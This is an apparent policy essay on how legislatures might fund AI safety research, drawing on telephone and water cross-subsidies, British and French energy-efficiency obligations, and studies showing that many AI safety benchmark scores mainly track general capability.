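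The government figures are totals over several years, so they are not comparable with an annual budget such as the up to $10 million that Congress gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation for 2026. The British institute's figure also seems to include the cost of setting up its original taskforce. The genealogy misses a lot of grant money. It records $335 million in grants from all funders between 2024 and mid-2026, whereas Coefficient Giving alone reports $519 million for 2024 and 2025. Its finding that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 is therefore doubtful.

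Safety work is also hard to define. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a widely used tally, counts only research on risks from advanced AI, such as existential risks (threats to humanity's survival). Much of the OpenAI Foundation's programme would fall outside that definition.

The largest unknown is how much developers themselves spend on safety. Zaremba writes that AI companies invest "substantial resources" in the safety of their models but gives no figure. Without that figure, a legislator can't tell whether a $100 million levy would double the industry's shared research or increase it by a few per cent. Requiring developers to report their safety payroll and computing costs under a common definition would be a cheap first step.

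### Building a total from a list

One way to set the size of a fund is to list the work it should buy and add up the cost. The AI Safety Fund's 11 projects cost a little over $5 million, or roughly $455,000 each. Coefficient Giving has recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory. At those prices, 100 small projects and two laboratories of Redwood's size would cost about $115 million a year. (The list is an illustration, not a recommendation.)

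This method fits the "sufficient" rule, because officials can check each item and collect only the money needed to fund the list. However, the experts best able to write the list often work for the organisations that would receive the money, so they have little reason to leave anything off.

The supply of people also limits how much it makes sense to spend. Coefficient Giving reports having more promising projects than people to work on them, and says its main constraint is its own shortage of staff. A new fund that tried to spend $1 billion in its first year might mostly raise salaries.

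### Weighing risk against spending

Another way to decide on funding is to ask how much a reduction in risk is worth. Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis, even without special weight on distant generations, implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones applied this kind of reasoning quantitatively to AI.

US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Jones's baseline assumes a 1% chance that AI causes human extinction after ten years, that money could remove at most half of this risk, and that spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. If a country spends a share *s* of its GDP on safety every year for ten years, the remaining risk is

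1% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5^(10*s*)).

The model then calculates the share at which giving up a little more consumption is no longer worth the reduction in risk. Changing one assumption at a time changes this share substantially.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
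| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not half | 7.2% |
| The welfare of one future generation also counts | 29.5% |

In Jones's simulations, which drew the assumptions at random, the best amount to spend on safety averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs.

The best amount to spend was zero in about a third of the paper's runs, and a short test shows when this happens. The test multiplies three numbers: the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate (0.5), the number of years (10), and the amount people would pay to eliminate all of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP (0.6). Some spending is justified if the product is above 1, and the baseline product is 3. If the money were a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best amount would be zero.

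The units also appear to be wrong. The 0.6 means that people would pay 60% of one year's GDP, in total, to remove all the removable risk. But spending 15.8% a year for ten years adds up to 158% of a year's GDP, and it removes only two-thirds of that risk. The formula seems to include ten years of spending in the benefit but only one year in the cost. Counting ten years in both would cut the baseline product from 3 to 0.3, and the best amount to spend would be zero.

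Safety research may still be a good investment, because the assumption that removing half the removable risk would cost a year of national output is a guess. If spending 0.1% of one year's GDP, about $85 a person, removed just 1% of the removable risk, the reduction would be worth $500 a person at $10 million a life. The return depends on how much risk each dollar removes, which nobody has measured.

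Danial Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* raises further doubts. Estimates of the risk rely on surveys of AI researchers, whose answers may depend on how the questions are framed. Jones compares AI with Covid-19, but the cost of lockdowns was much easier to define than the cost of making AI safe. Most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how companies develop AI. Lashkari put all American investment in AI at about 1% of GDP, so Jones's 1% threshold would have meant spending about as much on safety as on AI itself.

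A legislature could reasonably use this kind of analysis to justify having a fund, but not to set its size. Basing the size on a list of work to be funded, with the cost of each item, is less ambitious but much easier to defend when a developer asks what its money is for.

### Would a levy displace voluntary funding?

A common objection to compulsory funding is that it replaces money people would have given anyway. If a $100 million levy led donors and companies to cut their own funding by $60 million, the field would gain only $40 million. No government has yet charged AI developers a research levy, so no one has measured this effect directly, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

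Two examples suggest that displacement need not be large. OpenAI gave its $7.5 million to a programme that the British government had already set up, so public money attracted a private gift in that case. Coefficient Giving expects a wave of new philanthropic money and is expanding partly to prepare for it, because organisations need time to hire before they can use larger sums. A donor worried about duplication might have held back instead. But one gift and one donor's strategy are thin evidence, and neither involved a compulsory charge.

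The amount of existing funding that a levy could displace differs greatly by source. The AI Safety Fund and OpenAI's two gifts come to about $20 million over three years, including some philanthropic money. If a $100 million levy ended all such giving, the field would still have much more money in the first year. Philanthropies give far more, but a foundation that stopped funding evaluations could move its money to safety work that the levy did not cover. The most serious loss would be in companies' own published research. Nobody knows how much of it they do now, so a cut would be hard to detect.

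Voluntary funding can vanish quickly. The FTX Future Fund, backed by a cryptocurrency exchange, gave at least $18.7 million to AI safety between February and August 2022, according to the genealogy. FTX collapsed that November, the grants stopped and some recipients had to return money. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, puts the next wave of funding at $40 billion a year and reports that it depends on two stock-market listings. If those shares did badly, donors would have less to give, whether or not the risk from AI had changed. A levy on revenue would also fall in a slump, but probably by less than the value of a donor's shares.

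## Paying through prices: cross-subsidy in telephone and water charges

A legislature that knows what research it wants could try to fund it without a new tax by letting developers recover the cost from their customers. Telephone and water regulators have long funded unprofitable service this way, through cross-subsidies in which some customers pay more to cover the cost of serving others.

### A small worked tariff

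Suppose a telephone company has 10 business customers and 30 households, and each line costs $20 a month to supply. The regulator wants households to pay only $15, so it sets the business price at $35. Together, the businesses pay $150 a month above cost, which covers the $150 shortfall from households, and the company breaks even.

Now a rival with the same costs enters the market. It has no duty to serve households, so it offers lines only to businesses, at $25.

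| Situation | Company's revenue | Company's cost | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rival enters | $800 | $800 | $0 |
| Four businesses leave | $660 | $720 | −$60 |
| All ten businesses leave | $450 | $600 | −$150 |

The company would have to charge its six remaining businesses $45 to recover the first $60 from them, which would make the rival's offer still more attractive. Even an inefficient rival that spent $30 on each line could win customers at $34, and the country would be paying $10 more than necessary for each of those lines.

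The regulator can keep the household price at $15 by banning rivals. It can also levy $15 a month on every business line, whoever supplies it, and pass the money to households. A rival with costs of $20 would then have to charge at least $35 and would gain nothing by not serving households. A rival that could supply lines for $12 could still undercut the old company, and its customers would still contribute $15.

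*Cross-Subsidy Analysis with More Than Two Services* (Faulhaber, 2005) discusses two standard tests for cross-subsidy, which regulators and scholars have often misapplied. Under the incremental-cost test, customers receive a subsidy if they pay less than the extra cost of serving them. Under the stand-alone test, they subsidise others if they pay more than it would cost to serve them alone. In the example, both costs are $20. Real networks are harder to analyse because services share equipment. A household needs the same wire for local and long-distance calls, so any division of the wire's cost between the two is partly arbitrary.

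### How long-distance calls paid for local lines

After the Second World War, new technology made long-distance calls much cheaper to carry but did little to reduce the cost of local lines. *Why Local Rates Are Rising* (Johnson 1983) describes how state regulators, under pressure from local voters, pushed for a share of the savings. They and the FCC repeatedly changed the formula for dividing costs, and each change made interstate callers pay more of the cost of local networks.

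By 1981, interstate calls were contributing more than $7 billion a year toward the cost of local lines. The average line in the Bell System, the network of local companies that AT&T owned, cost about $26 a month to provide, and households paid less than $10 of that. Interstate calls covered about $7, and services within each state covered the other $9. In Wyoming, where a line cost $45, interstate calls covered $25.

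Callers paid an average of about 14 cents a minute toward this subsidy. A firm that made 200 five-minute interstate calls a month therefore contributed about $140, although heavy use added nothing to the cost of its line. Such firms had good reason to bypass the local network, and some hotels in Atlantic City and Las Vegas were already doing so with microwave links. Only 1% of business customers produced about 40% of business revenue from ordinary interstate calls, so the system could lose a lot of money if even a few of them left.

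Competing carriers such as MCI also threatened the cross-subsidy. According to the FCC's *Trends in Telephone Service* (1996), two-thirds of the price of a long-distance call went to local companies by the early 1980s. AT&T mostly moved this money between its own subsidiaries, whereas MCI would have been paying it to its largest competitor.

AT&T gave up its local companies in 1984 to settle an antitrust case. The FCC then introduced a monthly charge on each line and made local companies cut their charges to long-distance carriers by the same amount. By 1996 the monthly charge was $3.50 for most households and $6 for most businesses. AT&T's share of interstate minutes fell from over 80% in late 1984 to about 56% at the end of 1995. Its average revenue per minute from interstate calls fell from 32 cents to 18 cents.

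Competition only partly explained the lower prices. McCloskey (1987) reported that AT&T could cut its long-distance rates by 11% largely because it was paying local companies less for connections. The FCC itself was removing much of the subsidy, partly because it expected large users to avoid paying it anyway.

The share of households with a telephone rose slightly after 1983, although many politicians had feared that higher local bills would force households to give up their telephones. Cheaper long-distance calls and new help for poor households probably contributed, but the rise still suggests that much of the old subsidy had gone to people who would have kept their telephones without it. Johnson, who paid $4.10 a month for a line, had wondered in print why other callers, some of them poor, should cover the rest of its cost.

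Some hidden subsidies survived until Congress ordered their replacement with an explicit fund. In *Access Charge Reform; Price Cap Performance Review for Local Exchange Carriers* (1997), the FCC admitted that it could not precisely identify the existing subsidies, so it did not know exactly how much money its rules were moving from one group of customers to another. It planned to rely partly on competition to reveal the subsidies, since a new company's prices would presumably contain none.

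### Who benefits from cheap water

Water companies often use a rising-block tariff, which sets a low price for the first units a household uses each month and a higher price for the rest. Suppose water costs $1 per cubic metre to supply, and the tariff is $0.50 for each of the first 10 cubic metres and $1.50 for each one after that. A household that uses 10 cubic metres pays $5 for water that costs $10 to supply, so it receives a $5 subsidy. One that uses 30 pays $35, which is $5 above cost and covers the first household's subsidy.

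This helps the poor only if they have their own connections and use less water than the rich. A family that buys water from a tanker gets no subsidy. Four poor families that share a tap and use 8 cubic metres each would receive a single bill for 32. They would pay $38, or $6 above cost, while a wealthy couple using 8 cubic metres would pay half the cost of its water.

According to the World Bank's *Water and Sanitation Subsidies Need to Better Benefit the Poor* (2019), water and sanitation subsidies total about $320 billion a year worldwide, excluding China and India. The Bank's study of ten low- and middle-income countries found that the richest fifth of the population received 56% of the money and the poorest fifth received 6%.

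Abramovsky, Andrés and colleagues (2020) produced these figures in *Unpacking Piped Water Consumption Subsidies*. They took each household's spending on water from national surveys, mostly from 2015 or 2016, and used the local tariff to calculate how much water it had bought. They then multiplied that quantity by the gap between the full cost of supply and the price the household paid. In the table, "poor" means the poorest 40% of households.

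| Country | Tariff | Poor households with piped water | Subsidy going to poorest fifth | Subsidy going to richest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda | Fixed price per unit | 0.9% | 1% | 85% |
| Niger | Rising block | 0.1% | 0% | 85% |
| Ethiopia | Rising block | 2.4% | 1% | 83% |
| Mali | Rising block | 0.9% | 1% | 75% |
| Bangladesh | Varies by company | 4.7% | 5% | 53% |
| Jamaica | Rising block | 57.4% | 7% | 42% |
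| Nigeria | Fixed price per unit | 10.5% | 11% | 41% |
| El Salvador | Varies with volume | 67.9% | 6% | 38% |
| Panama | Rising block | 82.6% | 12% | 33% |
| Vietnam (five regions) | Rising block | 50.4% | 13% | 26% |

Differences in access to piped water explain most of the pattern. Hardly any poor households in Niger have piped water, so no tariff could have reached the rest. Nigeria does better because piped water is almost as rare among its other households as among the poor. Better access doesn't completely solve the problem, since most poor households in Panama have piped water and the richest fifth still receives more than twice as much subsidy as the poorest fifth.

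These figures cover all underpriced water, regardless of who makes up the difference. The average price was below the full cost in all ten countries, so other customers cannot have paid for the whole subsidy, and governments often covered part of the gap. Many of the quantities are estimates. Some households with piped water reported spending nothing on it, and the researchers assumed that they used a typical amount. This makes the exact shares less certain but does not affect the finding that many poor households have no connection.

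### Colombia's neighbourhood classes

Colombia tried to direct its cross-subsidy more carefully. A 1994 law sorts homes into six classes, from 1 (poorest) to 6 (richest), based on the building's exterior and immediate surroundings. DANE's *Preguntas frecuentes estratificación*, a guide from the national statistics office, explains that classes 1 to 3 receive subsidised utilities, class 4 pays the cost of the service, and classes 5 and 6 pay a surcharge.

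The system was cheap to set up because inspectors could classify a house from the street without asking about anyone's income. But buildings were a poor guide to who needed help. *A targeting policy for tackling inequality in the developing world* (Quiñones, Martínez and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2005 government finding that about 58% of the subsidies went to households that should have been contributing. Among people in class 2 homes, 31% were in the top two-fifths of the country by income.

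The classes also went out of date. Household poverty fell between 2011 and 2017, yet the share of homes in each class hardly changed. In Bogotá, Medellín and Cali, the balance between surcharges and subsidies worsened over the same period. A utility can therefore run short of money even without losing customers to a rival, because too few customers are in the classes that pay extra.

Local politics makes the classes hard to correct. Each town's mayor is responsible for classifying its homes, and moving a home into a higher class raises the bills of people who vote. In the prologue to *Los límites de la estratificación*, Jorge Iván González describes this as very damaging politically. A mayor can favour these voters simply by leaving an old class in place. In April 2025, Colombia's Procuraduría General de la Nación, which oversees public officials, warned in *Procuraduría refuerza vigilancia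 sobre estratificación socioeconómica para mejorar acceso a servicios públicos* that classifications were out of date in several areas. It gave mayors 13 days to submit new ones.

Homeowners have a further reason to resist reclassification. *Stratification and Public Utility Services in Colombia* presents evidence that most of the subsidy is reflected in house prices, because buyers will pay more for a home with cheap utilities. A family that bought at the higher price would face larger bills and a lower resale value if the mayor reclassified the house.

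### Why governments use cross-subsidy anyway

The American telephone subsidy moved billions of dollars a year without a new tax or a separate fund. As long as customers couldn't switch to another provider, the income was also more dependable than money Congress had to approve each year. Johnson noted that politicians tend to prefer subsidies that don't appear in anyone's budget.

That convenience has drawbacks for the public. Nobody voted on the size of the telephone subsidy, and no published account showed who paid it and who received it. The subsidy also discouraged useful calls, which a 1978 government study valued at about $1.7 billion a year. Local companies had less reason to economise, because higher costs brought them larger payments. According to *Cross Subsidies in Public Services*, published by the Inter-American Development Bank, international lenders usually advise setting prices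 that cover the full cost of a service and avoiding cross-subsidies.

An explicit fund can also send money to the wrong people, but its payments are easier to check. Finding out who was benefiting from cheap water took household surveys and a model of water companies' costs.

### Safety research paid for from product revenue

When an AI developer funds published safety research from its sales, a rival that does no such research can charge less. The price difference depends on how much the developer spends relative to its revenue. If a developer with $20 billion in revenue spent $100 million on shared research, the programme would cost 0.5% of revenue, and a rival could offer a $10 service for $9.95. Few customers would switch to save five cents. For a developer with $1 billion in revenue, the same programme would cost 10% of revenue, and the rival could charge $9.

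High profit margins would make this research easier to afford but would not oblige developers to do it. AT&T's surplus reached local customers because regulators controlled its prices and the formula for dividing its revenue. An unregulated developer with a similar surplus could spend it on a larger training run. A developer that loses money has no surplus, so its investors pay for the research and may stop when funds are short.

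A concentrated market helps somewhat more, because a dominant company gets back more of the benefit from shared research and has fewer rivals. But the company's dominance might not last, since a large customer can download a free model and run it on its own computers, much as the hotels installed microwave links. If a few heavy users provide most of a developer's revenue, the money for shared research could disappear even if most customers stayed.

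Governments could protect the surplus by licensing a few developers and regulating their prices, but customers would have less choice and would probably pay more. The regulator would also have to work out what share of each price went to safety research. The FCC could not do this for telephone subsidies, even though it prescribed the companies' accounting rules. An AI developer may use the same computers and engineers for a product one week and a safety experiment the next, so the regulator's estimate would depend on an accounting rule that the company had a strong incentive to interpret loosely.

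Cheap water mostly reached households that already had pipes. Similarly, research money that stays inside a developer will probably go first to its existing teams and to faults in its own models. Some of that work would help other laboratories, but nobody outside the developer would have chosen it for that purpose.

Voluntary cross-subsidy can therefore support modest research programmes at large, profitable developers, but a legislature should not rely on it for much more. The alternative is to charge every developer, or to require each one to do a measured amount of work. In 1983, Congress considered charging every long-distance carrier, including those that bypassed local lines. Johnson objected that this would penalise new and cheaper technology. Companies that offer small, inexpensive AI models could make the same objection.

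## Requiring companies to do the work themselves

Under a delivery duty, developers do the safety work or buy it instead of paying into a fund. The legislature sets a total, divides it among the companies, lists the work that counts and fixes how much credit each item earns. A regulator then checks the companies' claims and penalises companies that fall short. Each company can look for the cheapest way to earn its credits, which keeps costs down but has also caused most of the problems with these duties.

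### Working out what a duty costs

European telecoms law starts from a simpler case, in which one company carries the whole duty. The regulator designates a provider, usually the old national telephone company, and works out what the duty costs it:

net cost = costs the company would avoid without the duty − revenue from the customers concerned − intangible benefits

Suppose a remote exchange costs €900,000 a year to run and its customers pay €600,000. The company also benefits from serving everybody, because people who move house already know its name, and the regulator values this benefit at €100,000. The net cost is therefore €200,000. The regulator then considers whether that is an unfair burden for a company of that size and market position. If so, the government can compensate the company from public funds or through a charge on its competitors.

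Intangible benefits can decide whether a company is compensated for work it is required to do. When Ofcom reviewed BT's duty to provide telephone service in 2006, it put the cost at very roughly £55–75 million a year and the benefits to BT at about £60 million. It found that the duty was not an unfair burden on BT and did not set up a compensation fund.

The same calculation applies to an AI developer that spends $10 million building and publishing an interpretability tool. If it would have spent $6 million on the tool anyway to fix its own products, and the publicity saves $1 million in recruitment, the net cost is $3 million. The $6 million is the hardest figure to verify, because nobody outside the developer can see which experiments it would have run without the law. A telephone regulator, by contrast, can check which customers cost more to serve than they pay. Additionality is therefore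 harder to show than cost, and British energy regulators had trouble showing it even for programs that supplied light bulbs.

### Light bulbs in the cupboard

Between 2008 and 2012, the Carbon Emissions Reduction Target required British gas and electricity suppliers with more than 50,000 household customers to cut carbon emissions from people's homes (Department of Energy and Climate Change, *Explanatory Memorandum to the Electricity and Gas (Carbon Emissions Reduction) (Amendment) Order*, 2009). In 2009 the government raised the overall target from 154 million to 185 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, counted over the whole life of the energy-saving measures. A supplier could subsidise insulation or efficient bulbs, hire someone else to run its programme, or buy savings from another supplier.

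Each bulb or insulated loft earned a fixed score, which the supplier multiplied by the number it had provided, so nobody had to meter the savings. Because bulbs were cheap and easy to post, suppliers sent out huge numbers of them, often to people who had not asked for any. By mid-2009 they could claim credit for about 200 million bulbs, including those sold in shops.

The government ended credit for posted bulbs from January 2010 but still allowed subsidised sales in shops. Ofgem, the energy regulator, required no checks on those sales because it assumed that anyone who chose a bulb would install it. In December 2010 it dropped that assumption in a letter to suppliers, *CERT* (2010). By then suppliers had promoted more than 250 million bulbs, roughly ten for every household in Great Britain. The minister, Greg Barker, had complained to Parliament of "people having cupboards full of light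 bulbs which save no energy".

Ofgem made the suppliers survey people who bought bulbs between January and March 2011, and published the results in *CERT* (Ofgem, 2011). Buyers had installed 75.2% of the bulbs and expected to install another 2.8% within a year. Ofgem estimated that they would install a further 11% as old bulbs broke before the scheme ended, so it proposed crediting suppliers for 89% of the bulbs, a deduction of 11%. No supplier challenged the deduction, and McBurney (2011) confirmed it in *CERT*.

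The correction was mild. The suppliers had commissioned the survey themselves, it relied on customers' word, and the deduction covered only three months of sales. At the same rate, about 27 million of the earlier 250 million bulbs would also have lost their credit. The rate was probably higher for bulbs sent by post, since nobody had chosen them. Suppliers still objected that the change was retrospective, but Ofgem replied that any credit was only an estimate until its final decision.

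Some buyers would also have bought efficient bulbs without a subsidy. A 2010 UK government impact assessment raised this objection to efficient products that suppliers promoted through shops and the post, because energy labels already encouraged people to buy them. Suppose suppliers claim credit for 100 bulbs and customers install 89. If customers would have bought half of those anyway, the scheme caused about 45 installations. If each bulb also saves 20% less energy than its score implies, the real saving equals the credited saving from about 36 bulbs.

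The government later extended the scheme to December 2012 and raised the target to 293 million tonnes. DECC's *Paving the way for a Green Deal* proposed dropping bulbs from the eligible list and requiring suppliers to meet 65% of the increase through insulation. That would have fixed the problem with bulbs, but suppliers would still have earned credit for estimated savings from the remaining measures.

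### Insulation that lets in the damp

Under the next scheme, the Energy Company Obligation (ECO), suppliers pay for insulation and heating work, mostly in low-income homes, and recover the cost through energy bills. *Energy efficiency installations under the Energy Company Obligation* (National Audit Office, 2025) documents the worst results, which come from ECO's fourth phase and a smaller companion scheme.

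The energy department and Ofgem commissioned inspections of 758 homes. Of the 378 with external wall insulation, 98% had major faults that needed repair, often because water could get in behind the insulation. Of the 380 with internal wall insulation, 29% had major faults. Because the samples were random, officials could estimate that 22,000 to 23,000 homes had faulty external insulation and 9,000 to 13,000 had faulty internal insulation. Repairing external insulation normally costs £5,000 to £18,000 a home if the work happens before serious damage, so repairing the external walls alone could cost between £110 million and about £410 million.

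Ofgem also suspected fraud, estimating in November 2024 that installers had falsified claims for 5,600 to 16,500 homes. These claims were worth £56 million to £165 million, or 1.3–3.9% of spending up to March 2025. The audit office warned that the data were too poor to give a reliable total.

Poor skills explain some of the faults. But officials found major faults in only 12% of external and 10% of internal wall insulation when they inspected two grant schemes that the government funded directly. Although those samples were smaller and the schemes differed in other ways, a gap between 12% and 98% is hard to explain by workers' training alone. Unlike ECO, the grant schemes had an agent to oversee them.

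Under ECO, nobody with power over the money had much reason to look for bad work. Installers could charge more when the predicted savings were higher, so they gained by exaggerating the savings and cutting costs. The coordinator who was supposed to check the work often depended on the installer for pay. Suppliers' only specific duty on quality was to use registered businesses. TrustMark, the private body in charge of quality, was funded mainly by a £45 fee for each installation and couldn't analyse its data properly until late 2024.

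Installers could also reduce how often they were inspected. Certification bodies had to inspect between 3% and 7% of an installer's external wall jobs, depending on the installer's record. An installer could sign up with several bodies, or move between them, so that each body saw only a short history and inspected close to the minimum. Some installers may have under-reported how many jobs they had done.

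The government suspended 38 installers, and by September 2025 certification bodies had reinstated 21 of them. Installers had fully repaired 2,934 homes, less than a tenth of the estimated total. Ofgem and the certification bodies agreed that an installer should no longer use more than one body for the same type of work. In November 2025 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, announced that the government would scrap the obligation. *A home insulation fiasco* (Rosenow, Boardman and Archer-Brown, 2025) blames a failure of governance, in which the government left a complex task to the market.

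### France's certificates

French energy suppliers also have multi-year energy savings targets (Basteri, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They earn certificates for approved work, with a fixed number for a standard job. France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes, describes the scheme as complex and costly, with uncertain results, in the full title of its report *Les certificats d'économies d'énergie* (2024).

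CLER (2025), a network that campaigns on energy policy, puts the cost at €5–6 billion a year, or about €160 for an average household, and calls the savings theoretical. It cites the audit court's finding that the charge weighs about four times as heavily on the poorest households as on the richest. A delivery duty can therefore work much like a tax, though the money never appears in a public budget.

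The French state has tried to steer suppliers with bonus certificates for work it considers a priority, such as insulation and new heating systems, according to Institut Avant-garde (2026). A Sénat report describes an anti-fraud bill with tougher penalties and photo or video checks for some jobs. A photograph can show that an installer fitted something, but not how much energy the household saved or whether it would have paid for the work anyway.

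### What the duties achieved

Ofgem found that energy companies had achieved over 99% of what the British carbon target and a smaller community scheme required, and had provided more than six million professionally installed measures, as reported by London South East (2013). In Ofgem's *Carbon Emissions Reduction Target Update* (2010), insulation accounts for 62% of the credited savings and lighting for 27%.

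The work also looked cheap, because the British government expected suppliers to spend £3.2 billion to save 185 million tonnes, or about £17 a tonne. But the estimate of tonnes saved used the same assumed scores that gave full credit to bulbs in cupboards, and households and landlords also paid part of the cost. Some of the savings were real. Official comparisons of gas-meter readings have typically found that filling a home's cavity walls cuts its gas use by somewhat less than a tenth.

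Costs per home rose steeply under ECO, as the audit office's figures show. (They are not adjusted for inflation.)

| Phase | Homes | Cost | Cost per home | Failures in quality checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECO1, 2013–15 | 1,115,200 | £2.4bn | £2,150 | 10% |
| ECO2, 2015–18 | 717,900 | £1.4bn | £1,950 | 6% |
| ECO3, 2018–22 | 574,000 | £1.8bn | £3,140 | 11% |
| ECO4, to March 2025 | 243,900 | £4.0bn | £16,400 | 98% of external walls, 29% of internal walls |

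The fourth phase targeted homes in worse condition and fitted more than three measures in each, so its cost is not directly comparable. The failure rates are not comparable either, because the earlier checks used different standards and did not use random samples. Still, the government expected a household in the fourth phase to save at most £450 a year on bills, so it would take at least 36 years for the savings to cover the cost.

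Penalties were small but not trivial. E.ON claimed to have given away 3.4 million bulbs in 2010, but Ofgem found the figure was wrong. According to IEMA's *Inaccurate CERT report costs E.ON £3m*, the company had to pay a £500,000 fine and £2.5 million to customers for an error worth 1% of its carbon commitment.

### Credits for AI safety work

In each of these schemes, companies chose the work that cost them least per unit of credit. That gives good results only if credit rises in step with the real benefit.

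Suppose a law requires an AI developer to earn 100 credits a year. It gets one credit for publishing the result of a safety evaluation and 20 for publishing a new evaluation method. Running an existing evaluation costs $5,000, while developing a new method costs $400,000, or $20,000 per credit. The developer will run 100 existing evaluations for $500,000, although five new methods might be far more useful. To change that decision, the regulator would have to offer more than 80 credits per method. If it offered too many, developers would publish many trivial methods.

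British officials faced the same choice and gave innovative measures 50% extra credit, but let suppliers use the bonus for only 10% of their target. That cap limits the damage from a badly chosen bonus, and an AI regulator could copy it.

The same thinking applies to each kind of work that a law might require:

| Duty | If credit depends on | A developer could | Better basis for credit |
|---|---|---|---|
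| Run evaluations | Number of runs | Repeat easy tests that its models already pass | Results on hidden tests that the regulator chooses |
| Publish interpretability tools | Number of releases | Release undocumented code that works only on an obsolete model | Success by an outside team in finding planted faults |
| Publish safety datasets | Number of examples | Generate a million near-identical requests with its own chatbot | New failures that other laboratories find with the data |

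Insulation is easier to score than AI safety work because engineers can estimate the average saving from insulating one loft and apply it to thousands of similar lofts. An official can learn very little from one interpretability project about the value of the next. Delivery duties therefore suit repeatable tasks, such as running a fixed evaluation or keeping a dataset up to date, much better than open-ended research.

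### When a better model looks like a safer one

Measuring the safety of the finished model would avoid counting outputs, but a developer can raise many safety scores just by building a more capable model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens.

Researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to combine the scores into the single weighted total that best separated the models. This capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test scores. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and compared the rankings. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the exact reverse of the other.

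| Safety test | What a high score should mean | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists prompts meant to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't simply repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
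| WMDP biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety tests closely tracked general ability. For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. If the law rewarded higher TruthfulQA scores, a developer could probably earn credit with its next ordinary model without doing any extra safety work.

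Such an improvement may still make the model safer. The objection is that it would have happened anyway, like the sale of a bulb to someone who already planned to buy one. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good either, because a badly designed test could also be unrelated to capability.

The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of what to measure. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, one measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy among the language models, because it also improves when a model gets more answers right. The root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. A developer that could choose its own formula would have reason to pick the Brier score, since it could improve that score through ordinary gains in accuracy.

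*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) summarised the study online, and a commenter asked what "slope" meant, since the methods section never defined it. Slope matters because two tests can rank the models identically even if scores rise steeply on one and barely change on the other.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that a correlation can change greatly as researchers add models. They studied R-Judge, a test in which a model reads records of AI agents' actions and decides whether each is unsafe. The share of harmless records that models correctly cleared had a correlation of 0.85 with general knowledge among the first nine models, but only 0.16 among 20. A regulator that removed a test from its list based on nine models could easily have made a mistake.

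They also found that always answering "unsafe" on R-Judge beats five of the 21 real models. The benchmark's main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction *p* of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2*p*/(1 + *p*). In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so the program scores 0.690. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, would give it only 0.5, the same as guessing.

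Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 tests of capability and safety. Safety tests with the same label often ranked the models quite differently. The researchers also checked whether individual tests were mislabelled. OR-Bench, which measures whether a model refuses harmless requests, clearly fit its label. But BBQ-accuracy, officially a test of social bias, tracked reasoning tests more closely than other bias tests. A law that gave credit for "better bias scores" would therefore reward different things depending on the test.

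Existing safety tests also have gaps in coverage. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 tests and found that 81% covered only known, predefined risks and only 36 tests distinguished between levels of harm. If a duty rewarded scores on existing tests, developers would have little reason to look for dangers that no test yet covers.

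### Ten million dollars of computing credits

A developer might offer to meet part of its duty by giving outside researchers free use of its models. This access could be very useful to them, but its value is easy to exaggerate. Suppose a developer donates credits with a list price of $10 million and researchers use 70% of them. If large customers pay half the list price, and running the models costs the developer 20% of the list price, the credits used would be worth $3.5 million at the large-customer price and would cost the developer $1.4 million.

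| Way of valuing the donation | Value |
|---|---|
| List price of all the credits | $10.0 million |
| List price of the credits used | $7.0 million |
| Price that a large customer would pay for them | $3.5 million |
| Developer's extra cost of supplying them | $1.4 million |

If the law accepts list prices, the developer can meet a $10 million duty for $1.4 million. It might also benefit because researchers who build their software around its models may later become paying customers. European telecoms regulators would subtract that benefit as well.

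The lowest figure is not always right. If the developer's computers are at full capacity, each donated hour displaces a sale, so the price large customers pay is closer to the true cost. Access to an unreleased model has no market price. A workable rule would count only the credits researchers use, valued at the developer's proven extra cost or the lowest price it offers any large customer, whichever is less. When the computers are at full capacity, the extra cost would include the lost sale.

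The law should also limit how much of the duty a developer can meet this way. The British government capped energy advice and home energy displays at 2% of a supplier's target, to address concerns that they could displace insulation and other energy-saving measures. Where researchers especially need access to a model, the law could require that access separately and not count it toward the duty.

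### Making credit harder to game

A regulator could use a baseline to exclude work that a developer would do anyway. If the baseline depends on the company's own past work, as in the proposed tax credit, it penalises a developer for doing a lot voluntarily. An industry-wide baseline avoids this. For instance, the regulator could stop giving credit for a particular test once most large developers routinely run it before releasing a model. This would still reward some work that would have happened anyway, but a company could no longer earn more credit later by doing less this year.

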